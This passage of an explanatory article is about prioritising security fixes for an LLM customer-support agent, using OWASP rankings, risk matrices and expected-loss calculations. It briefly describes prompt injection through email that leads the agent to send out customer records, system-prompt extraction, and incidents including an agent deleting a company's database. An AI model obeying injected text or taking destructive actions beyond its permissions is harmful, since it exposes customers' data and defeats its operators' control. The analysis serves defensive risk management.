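This is plausible but hard to test with incident counts. A database would list ten incidents if attackers made 10,000 attempts and defences stopped all but ten, but also if attackers made only ten attempts and nobody stopped them. Removing the defences could add as many as 9,990 incidents in the first case and none in the second. To tell these cases apart, a team needs records of blocked attempts. Public databases of flaws and harms mostly don't contain them, but the team's own logs might.

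Even if OWASP is right, the defence effect is a better reason to keep existing defences than to buy more. The risk without any defences can be enormous even when another filter would barely reduce the risk that remains. For example, the company's filter on its system prompt is worth keeping even though a better one would save little.

Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. Recent tests suggest the opposite for the most expensive commercial models, at least against the attacks that testers have tried. Regardless of where prompt injection ranks, the project leaders' main advice is to build the surrounding system so that "nothing important breaks" when someone fools the model. The disagreement about detection matters less to a company that does this.

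A less reassuring explanation for the low count is that attacks succeed but nobody records them as prompt injection. The support agent would send stolen records from an authorised account, so the company might never notice the theft. If it did notice, it might report a data breach without finding the email that caused it, and the incident would then count as sensitive information disclosure.

### What a vulnerability database leaves out

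In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) examined 295 advisories from GitHub's database that mention language-model components. GitHub published them between January 2025 and January 2026. The database has no field showing whether a model is involved, so the researchers searched for keywords such as "llm" and "langchain" and then checked the 133 affected packages by hand.

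The standard labels in these advisories describe how the code fails. The most common label was code injection, followed by unsafe deserialisation and command injection, all of which existed long before language models. The researchers found no new kind of coding error. But in one advisory, for the spacy-llm package, the label recorded only that an attacker could inject code and left out that the attack worked through prompt templates and model-generated text.

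Two of the researchers then read a random sample of 100 advisories on relevant packages and sorted them into the categories of OWASP's 2025 list. Supply chain risks appeared in 44%, excessive agency in 20% and prompt injection in 18%. The high supply chain figure isn't surprising, since GitHub's database records flaws in packages that other developers install. The sample provides little evidence of how often a company's own settings cause harm.

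Prompt injection came third in this sample, but outside the top ten in OWASP's incident count. Labelling may explain part of the difference. Shifat and colleagues allowed an advisory to belong to several categories, and 37% did. A flaw in which injected text makes an agent with too many permissions run a command could count as prompt injection, excessive agency or both. If a classifier had to pick one, many of these cases could be counted under the category that describes the damage instead of under prompt injection. The databases also differ, so this comparison can't show which count is more accurate.

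Both counts miss weaknesses like findings A and B, which have no catalogue number and no package to name in an advisory. A database of AI harms can include such cases, but usually only after somebody has made them public. Uneven reporting could reverse a ranking. Suppose attackers manipulate 400 agents and exploit 100 coding flaws in a year. If 5% of the manipulations and 80% of the exploited flaws reach a database, it will contain 20 manipulations and 80 coding flaws, even though manipulations were four times as common.

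Giving such data only a quarter of the weight reduces the effect of the distortion but doesn't correct it. More years of data would reduce the noise that worries the project leaders, but the database would still miss the same kinds of incident.

### What voters might get wrong

The vote has different weaknesses. Patel points out that it reflects what practitioners worry about and focus on, which may not be what causes the most harm. Prompt injection has headed the list for three years, so practitioners who have read previous editions may rank it first out of familiarity. Attacks that make good conference talks are probably also easier to remember than an agent giving a customer the wrong refund rule.

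Some people in the field also have a commercial interest. OWASP's announcement (2026) names several security companies as new sponsors and quotes supporters that sell protection for agents, including Michael Bargury of Zenity, who says excessive agency's high ranking "tells enterprises where to start". This does not show that sponsors influenced the vote, and people who defend agents for a living are also the most likely to know how agents fail.

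Misinformation ranks high in the recorded incidents and is the clearest sign that the expert vote can underrate a risk. Invicti suggests that voters were thinking of earlier uses of language models, when a wrong answer stayed in a chat window. Programs now act on such answers, which is a good reason to rank misinformation higher. However, its place in the record might also reflect how easy it is to notice and report a false statement.

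### Why excessive agency rose from sixth to third

Excessive agency has better support than most entries because it ranked highly in both the expert vote and the incident record. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most applications were simple chat interfaces when the list began, whereas agents with memory, tools and permissions are now normal. More agents have caused damage because more of them are now able to.

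Agreement between expert rankings and incident databases is weaker evidence than it would be if the two were independent, because practitioners read about the same incidents that the databases record. A widely reported accident can raise both a risk's incident count and its expert ranking.

The total number of incidents can also rise while the risk per agent falls. Suppose companies ran 10,000 agents last year and 1% had a serious incident, for a total of 100. If they run 50,000 this year and 0.5% have one, the total rises to 250 while the risk per agent halves. OWASP is right to use the total in a list for the whole industry, much as a framework's maintainers count the losses of all their users. The support company needs the rate for agents like its own, which it can't calculate from incident records because they don't include the number of agents that ran without trouble.

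Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, objects to the high ranking. He argues that a system can repair its own security gaps only if people give it enough agency, and that restricting it leaves an organisation less secure. This may be a fair warning about agents that maintain software, but it doesn't apply to the support agent, because being able to email customer records to strangers doesn't help it repair anything. A company can grant permission to fix faults separately from permission to send data out.

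### A survey that contradicts its own document

OWASP also surveyed AIVSS contributors in December 2025 about the relative severity of the ten core risks. The same document lists these risks in what it calls "descending order of expert-assessed severity", but that order is very different from the survey's. The table shows a risk's survey rank as a range where OWASP reports only groups.

| Core risk | Place in the document's list | Approximate place in the survey |
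|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 1 | 4–6 |
| Access control violation | 2 | 1 |
| Cascading failures | 3 | 9–10 |
| Orchestration exploitation | 4 | 4–6 |
| Identity impersonation | 5 | 7–8 |
| Memory manipulation | 6 | 4–6 |
| Critical systems interaction | 7 | 2–3 |
| Supply chain | 8 | 7–8 |
| Untraceability | 9 | 9–10 |
| Goal manipulation | 10 | 2–3 |

Goal manipulation is last in the document's list but near the top in the survey, and it is also the main source of the first entry on the agentic Top 10. Cascading failures drop from third in the list to the bottom group in the survey. OWASP explains that contributors seemed to rank them low because they saw them as a consequence of earlier failures, not because they thought them harmless. The survey's results are meant to inform AIVSS, not to replace its scores, but a reader who treated the document's list as a ranking would start with different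 risks than one who used the survey.

The survey's averages also differed little. OWASP reports that they covered at most 31% of the possible range. If contributors ranked the ten risks from 1 to 10, the highest and lowest averages were at most about 2.8 places apart. They would have been 9 places apart if everyone had agreed on the order.

OWASP says contributors "consistently" ranked access control violation highest. On the same assumption, its average place was about 3 or worse, so it can't have been nearly everyone's first choice. The average of all ten places is always 5.5, and if access control had averaged much better than 3, the other nine risks couldn't all have stayed within 2.8 places of it.

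OWASP takes the narrow spread as support for treating the risks as closely connected and scoring them on several factors, but disagreement among contributors would explain it equally well. If half of them had ranked the risks in one order and half in the reverse order, every risk would have averaged 5.5, even though each person saw large differences between the risks. If contributors instead rated each risk separately, similar averages could mean that they thought all ten were serious.

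The number of respondents also matters, and the survey's write-up doesn't give it. If ten people ranked the risks at random, their average rankings would typically spread over about three places, which is roughly what OWASP found. With a hundred people, the spread would be about one place. A large survey could therefore support a distinction between the top and bottom groups, but not much of one between neighbouring risks, which would differ by about 0.3 of a place on average.

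### Which controls failed in three incidents of 2026?

A few well-documented cases provide another check on the rankings. The table classifies three agent incidents from the first half of 2026 by the control that failed and the matching entries on OWASP's list for LLM applications.

| Incident | Control that failed or was missing | Exposure | Possible entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered release of the coding tool Cline, February | Limits on what the issue-sorting agent could run and which files it shared | Seemed narrow but reached the publishing credentials | Prompt injection, excessive agency, supply chain |
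| Deletion of PocketOS's database, April | Limits on the agent's token, and confirmation before deletion | Broad | Excessive agency |
| Takeover of Instagram accounts, May | An identity check outside the model before a change of email address | Broad | Excessive agency, perhaps prompt injection |

Excessive agency fits all three incidents, which is consistent with its rise in the rankings. Classifying the incidents takes some judgement, however. The attacker's way into Cline is unproven, and the people who took over Instagram accounts mostly just asked for what they wanted, which could count as prompt injection or as an ordinary failure to check identity.

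None of the three incidents came from a weak filter on a narrow exposure like finding A. That seems to support putting broad exposures first, but incidents from narrow exposures are also less likely to make the news. A company that finds its system prompt on a forum has little reason to announce the leak, and few journalists would write about it.

Three cases would be too few to tell how common excessive agency is, even if they had been picked at random. If it played a part in only 37% of all incidents, three random ones would all involve it about 5% of the time. This sample was not random, because it includes only incidents that somebody investigated and described in enough detail to classify. The support company can learn from these cases that a missing check outside the model is enough to cause a serious loss. To estimate how often that happens in a year, the company would also need to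 know how many similar agents ran with the same gap without an incident.

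## How can a team rank its own list of findings?

The support company has to rank its own findings because it can't get their order from a published ranking or a count of incidents elsewhere. Suppose we add two more hypothetical findings to its list.

Finding C is an unpatched flaw in the agent's framework. The company has confirmed that an outsider can reach it and estimates the chance of a successful attack at 0.05 a year. The company estimates the loss at $3,000,000 because the attacker could run programs on its server. Installing and testing the fixed version takes one day.

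Finding D is incomplete logging. The logs don't show which email led to which action, so the company would be slow to notice and stop a theft. Improving the logging takes four days. It wouldn't prevent any attack, but the company thinks it would cut the losses from B and C by a fifth.

### What a risk matrix hides

Many teams would put these findings on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Each cell has a priority, and the team starts with the findings in the highest cells. The company might use this one:

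| Chance in a year | Loss under $100,000 | $100,000 to $1,000,000 | Over $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 0.5 | Medium | High | High |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | Low | Medium | High |
| Under 0.1 | Low | Low | Medium |

Finding B, the theft of customer records, scores High. Finding A, the leaked system prompt, and finding C both score Medium, although A's expected loss is $3,000 a year and C's is $150,000. Cox (2008) calls this range compression in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%.

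A matrix can also put findings in the wrong order. A 0.09 chance of losing $900,000 has an expected loss of $81,000, which is 27 times finding A's, but this matrix rates it Low and finding A Medium. It rates a 0.6 chance of losing $110,000 High, although the expected loss is lower, at $66,000.

Moving the boundaries between cells doesn't solve the problem. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009), a blog post that works through Cox's proofs, explains why. Points with the same expected loss form a downward curve, because a larger loss needs a smaller probability to give the same product. Cell edges are horizontal and vertical, so the curve must cut through some cells, which then contain risks from both sides of it.

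Cox therefore sets a weaker condition, that every risk in the top category should be larger than every risk in the bottom one. He adds that a small change should not move a risk straight from the bottom category to the top, and that equal risks should get equal ratings as far as a grid allows. Only one three-colour scheme for a three-by-three matrix meets all these conditions. In that scheme, the left column and bottom row are Low, the top right cell is High, and everything else is Medium.

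If the company recolours its matrix this way, finding A ($3,000), the $81,000 risk and finding C ($150,000) are all rated Low. Finding A no longer ranks wrongly above the $81,000 risk, but the team can't use the matrix to rank the three against each other.

### Does this matter in practice?

Matrices do worst when the likely risks are mild and the severe ones are rare. In Cox's example of a two-by-two matrix, likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and each axis divides at 0.5. Suppose the two numbers always add up to 0.75. A risk with likelihood 0.15 and severity 0.6 is rated Medium, and multiplying the two gives 0.09. A risk with likelihood 0.35 and severity 0.4 is rated Low, but multiplying them gives 0.14. Every Medium risk in this example is smaller than every Low risk, so a team would do better ranking them at random.

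This pattern is common, since organisations work hardest to make their worst accidents rare, and Findings A and C also have it. But we can't tell how often real matrices fail from an example designed to make them fail. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, checked this with Canadian data on twelve infections that a blood transfusion could pass on. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires.

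They found plenty of range compression, with calculated risks in the Low category running from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold difference. They found no ranking errors among the twelve real infections, and produced one only after adding four artificial data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that the problem is real but had limited practical scope here, and that a matrix should inform a decision but not determine it.

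Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, discusses 24 problems with risk matrices and recommends avoiding them altogether. Defenders usually say that matrices are quick, easy to use and good at getting people to talk about the same list. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends the matrix as a screening tool, to help decide which risks to treat first and which need no further attention for now.

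A matrix seems reasonable for screening a list of two hundred findings, since nobody will estimate a loss in dollars for each, and it can cut the list to twenty in an afternoon. It is a poor way to order those twenty. It doesn't account for how long each repair takes, and finding D has no obvious cell because poor logging does no harm until some other finding does. Wolters Kluwer, an information-services company, similarly argues that workplace safety teams should spend less time debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 and more time mapping accident scenarios and checking that the critical controls work.

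### Formulas that combine ratings

Some newer methods replace the grid with a formula. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) scores weaknesses in servers that give agents tools through the Model Context Protocol. It multiplies likelihood by impact, and calculates both from public catalogues of weaknesses and attack patterns. The impact score depends partly on how many kinds of consequence the catalogue lists for a weakness. This makes scoring thousands of weaknesses easy and repeatable, but the catalogue doesn't record whether a particular server holds sensitive data, such as customer records, or only public information, such as opening hours.

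Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, pay much more attention to the deployment. Their survey, from June, describes risk as

R = f(E, F, I, D, O)

where E is exposure (how many users, documents and tools can reach the system), F is how feasible the attack is, I is impact, D is the maturity of the defences, and O is observability, meaning how well the organisation could reconstruct what happened afterwards. They define all five parts but leave the function *f* unspecified.

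The choice of function can decide the ranking. Suppose the company rates each part from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. Finding A gets 5, 5, 1, 3 and 3, and finding C gets 2, 2, 5, 4 and 3. Adding the ratings puts A first, by 17 to 16, but multiplying them puts C first, by 240 to 225.

The five parts still make a good checklist. Observability is especially helpful, because a team that considers only likelihood and impact could easily omit finding D.

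### Estimating ranges

The main alternative to ratings is to estimate probabilities and losses directly, as ranges instead of single numbers. For finding C, the company's engineers might say that the chance of an attack is at least 0.01 a year, at most 0.13, and most likely 0.04. For the loss they might say $1,000,000, $7,000,000 and $2,500,000. A common way to turn three such numbers into an average is

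(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

This gives 0.05 and $3,000,000, the figures used for C above. Each average is higher than the most likely value because the range extends further above that value than below it. An engineer who gave only the most likely values would have underestimated the expected loss by a third.

A Monte Carlo simulation uses the whole range. It draws a probability and a loss at random from the ranges, multiplies them, and repeats this many thousands of times. The company can then see how often C is worse than another finding, as well as how bad it is on average. In *Bridging the Gap Between Cyber and Enterprise Risk*, the FAIR Institute welcomed references to this method and to three-point estimates in drafts of NIST's guidance. Its approval is to be expected because it promotes putting a money value on cyber risk.

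One objection is that the ranges come from people who have seen very few losses. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from millions of houses, but there is almost no such history for agents. If finding B's chance is 0.51 a year, the company would still have a 24% chance of seeing no theft in its first two years, so two years without a theft would be only weak evidence that the estimate is too high.

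Even pooled incident data can leave a risk's rank uncertain. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) calculated how precisely OWASP's incident records determine each risk's rank. Sensitive information disclosure, one of the better-measured entries, had a 90% probability of ranking between about first and sixth. Some others could rank anywhere from sixth to twentieth. Even a precise rank would not give the company the yearly probability it needs.

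*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (October 2026) handles this kind of uncertainty by separating impact from the technical evidence. The system's owner supplies or approves an impact level from 0 to 3. In the paper's experiments on public projects, where no owner was available, every attack was given the same impact level. This avoids inventing numbers, but a team that did the same with findings A and B would lose the most important difference between them.

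Wide ranges are still better than a "Medium" rating, provided that the team keeps them wide. Multiplying finding C's two lowest values gives an expected loss of $10,000 a year, and multiplying its two highest gives $910,000. Even the low end is more than three times finding A's expected loss.

### Savings per engineer-day

The company can now rank all four findings by the expected loss each repair removes per day of work. Finding B's figures are those worked out earlier for restricting who can receive the agent's email, and finding C's are based on the assumption that the upgrade removes the flaw completely.

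| Finding | Saved per year | Days | Saved per day, if done now | Saved per day, in its place in the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: framework flaw | $150,000 | 1 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| B: customer records sent out | $901,800 | 10 | $90,180 | $90,180 |
| D: incomplete logging | $234,000 | 4 | $58,500 | $5,910 |
| A: system prompt revealed | At most $3,000 | 5 | At most $600 | At most $600 |

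The order is C, B, D, A. Finding C goes first even though B's expected loss is nearly seven times larger, because C takes only a day.

D's value depends on what the company has already fixed. At the start, B and C together have an expected loss of $1,170,000, and the logging would save a fifth of that, or $234,000. Once the company has repaired both, the remaining expected loss is $118,200, so the logging saves only $23,640 a year, or $5,910 per day of work. A team that never updated its figures would then think D almost ten times as valuable as it is. The company should therefore recalculate the list after each repair.

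If the recipient restriction has to wait for another department's approval, D is worth $51,000 a day in the meantime, so the engineers should work on the logging rather than the prompt filter while they wait.

Dividing by days works well when the team will eventually do everything on the list, but it can mislead when the team will run out of time first. Suppose the engineers have ten days before they move to another project. If they start with C, they can't finish B, and the most they can save is about $357,000 a year, by doing C, D and A. Spending all ten days on B would save $901,800 a year.

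### How wrong would the estimates have to be?

All these figures rest on guesses. The company can use a break-even test to find how wrong the guesses would have to be to change the ranking, instead of trying to make each guess precise.

| Order to test | What would reverse it | Error needed |
|---|---|---|
| C before B | C's chance is below about 3% a year, not 5% | 1.7 times |
| B before D | Logging cuts losses by more than about 35%, not 20% | 1.8 times |
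| D before A | Logging cuts losses by less than about 2%, not 20% | 10 times |
| B before A | The restriction saves less than $6,000 a year, not $901,800 | 150 times |

Engineers may not know whether the chance of a theft is 0.2 or 0.5, but they can usually say whether their estimate of the saving could be 150 times too high. For finding B's estimate to be that far off, the restriction would have to lower the yearly chance of a theft by only 0.3 percentage points. The least favourable assumption the company considered about its two routes is that a single attacker takes the best open one. Even then, the restriction saves $540,000, or 90 times as much per day as the filter.

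The test also shows which estimates deserve more work. Finding A's don't need refining, but the order of C and B is much less certain. To show how much a mistake there would matter, the next table gives the expected loss over the 20 working days that the four repairs take, assuming 260 working days in a year and a filter that works perfectly.

| Order | Expected loss during the work |
|---|---|
| C, B, D, A | $47,600 |
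| B, C, D, A | $49,900 |
| D, C, B, A | $55,000 |
| A, C, B, D | $68,100 |

Swapping C and B costs about $2,300, and a long meeting to decide their order could easily cost more than that. Starting with A costs about $20,500.

A severity score, however precise, can't show how wrong the assessor would have to be before the ranking should change. For example, under AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for agents, findings A and B scored 7.5 and 9.6 without controls, but those scores don't show how large an error would put A first.

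The test changes only one estimate at a time, so it can miss errors that combine. If B's saving were 10 times too high and A's loss were $75,000 instead of $5,000, A and B would rank equally, and each of those errors is more plausible than a single error by a factor of 150. The test also can't reveal an attack route that nobody has thought of.

### Losses the company could not survive

Expected loss is a poor guide when a single loss would bankrupt the company. With $2,500,000 in reserve, for example, the company could survive the theft in finding B but not the attack in finding C.

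This doesn't change the ranking above, where C is already first. If the upgrade took three days, however, C would save $50,000 per day of work and B $90,180, so ranking by expected loss would put B first. That ranking uses a loss of $3,000,000 for C, which is too low because it leaves out the cost of closing the business. If the owners think closure would cost them more than about $5,400,000 in total, C should still go first.

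It is better to write down the larger figure than to declare C a special case, because other people can then challenge the figure. The team should name the ruinous loss and the steps that lead to it, as it would for a minor flaw that supposedly leads to a larger harm. The same reasoning applies to harm that money can't put right, such as an injury.

Another approach is to set a limit before ranking anything. The company might decide to tolerate at most a 1% yearly chance of a loss above $2,500,000. Finding C exceeds that limit, but B doesn't. The engineers would bring everything within the limit first, then rank the rest by savings per day. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), a guide that connects security risks to an organisation's other risks, similarly considers security risks against the organisation's risk appetite and tolerance, roughly how much risk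 its leaders will accept.

### How much is a repair worth paying for?

Savings per day put the repairs in order, but some repairs may not be worth doing at all. The best-known model of this decision comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. Let *v* be the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more, and *L* the loss from a success multiplied by the chance that somebody attacks. The expected loss is then *vL*. If the firm spends *z*, the chance of success falls to *S(z, v)*, and the net benefit is

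[*v* − *S(z, v)*] × *L* − *z*

The firm should keep spending until the last dollar removes exactly one dollar of expected loss.

In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, *v* = 1, *L* = $400,000 and *S* = *v* ÷ (0.00001*z* + 1). Spending $100,000 halves the chance of a breach, which cuts the expected loss from $400,000 to $200,000. Each extra dollar saves less than a dollar, so the best budget is $100,000, or 25% of the original expected loss.

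Gordon and Loeb studied two broad families of the function *S* and found that the best budget never exceeded 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss. The result assumes that the firm cares only about average outcomes, faces one threat and decides once. It also assumes that each extra dollar buys less protection than the one before and that there are no fixed costs. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses because a firm facing one would no longer care only about average outcomes.

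Gordon and Loeb left open whether 37% was a limit for every function that meets their conditions. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson showed that it isn't by constructing a function for which the best budget comes close to 50%. He also showed that the best budget can approach 100% if one technical condition on the smoothness of the curve is dropped. He adds that there is no reason to assume either of the original families of functions describes a real security problem.

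Maryland Smith Research's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026) reports that Gordon, Loeb and Lei Zhou now recommend the figure as a general ceiling for budgets against AI-driven attacks. One difficulty they list is extreme uncertainty about the probability of a breach, which is also the company's main difficulty.

The ceiling is still a useful rough check at the extremes. If an engineer-day costs $1,000, the recipient restriction costs $10,000, about 1% of finding B's expected loss, so the exact percentage doesn't matter. The better filter for finding A costs $5,000 and saves at most $3,000 a year, so it would have to work perfectly for 20 months to pay for itself. Finding A is last on the list, and based on its direct losses alone, the company might reasonably never fix it.

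The model fits finding D badly because logging is a single investment that protects several sets of information with related risks, a case Gordon and Loeb did not cover. A team can still use their more general conclusion that the value of an investment depends on how much it reduces the expected loss, not on how large the loss or vulnerability was to begin with.

### Recording what stays unfixed

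If the company leaves finding A alone, it should write down why. Otherwise the next security test will report the same leak, and somebody will have to repeat the argument. The reason could go in a short entry in a risk register, the maintained list of an organisation's risks that NIST's guide uses.

| Field | Entry for finding A |
|---|---|
| Scenario | A user gets the agent to reveal its system prompt, which contains no passwords or customer data |
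| Estimates | Chance 0.6 a year with the current filter; loss $5,000; repair 5 days; all guesses by the support team |
| Reason for deferral | Saves at most $600 per day of work; the saving from B would have to be 150 times too high to change the order |
| Residual risk accepted by | The head of customer support, by name, with the date |
| Reopen if | The agent gets a new tool, permission, data source or model; someone edits the prompt; tests show that the prompt helps an attacker steal records |

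The person who accepts the risk should have the authority to pay for the repair and be accountable for the loss. An engineer who closes a ticket usually has neither the authority nor the accountability. Maryland Smith Research notes that finance chiefs often control the budget while security chiefs carry the responsibility. In that case, both should probably sign off on the risk.

Finding B also needs an entry in the register, even after its repair, because it is still the company's largest risk and a list of only the deferred findings would omit it. With the restriction in place, the expected loss is still $118,200 a year, nearly 40 times finding A's entire expected loss, and better logging would reduce it only to $94,560.

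The conditions for reopening matter more for an agent than for most software, because its risks can change while its code stays the same. Natanzi and Tang recommend versioned security tests, since an update to the model or prompt can alter the agent's behaviour, and a review process for new tools. Suppose the company switches to a cheaper model and the chance of theft on each restricted route rises from 0.03 to 0.06. The expected loss from finding B would almost double, to $232,800, and the approval signed for $118,200 would no longer cover it.
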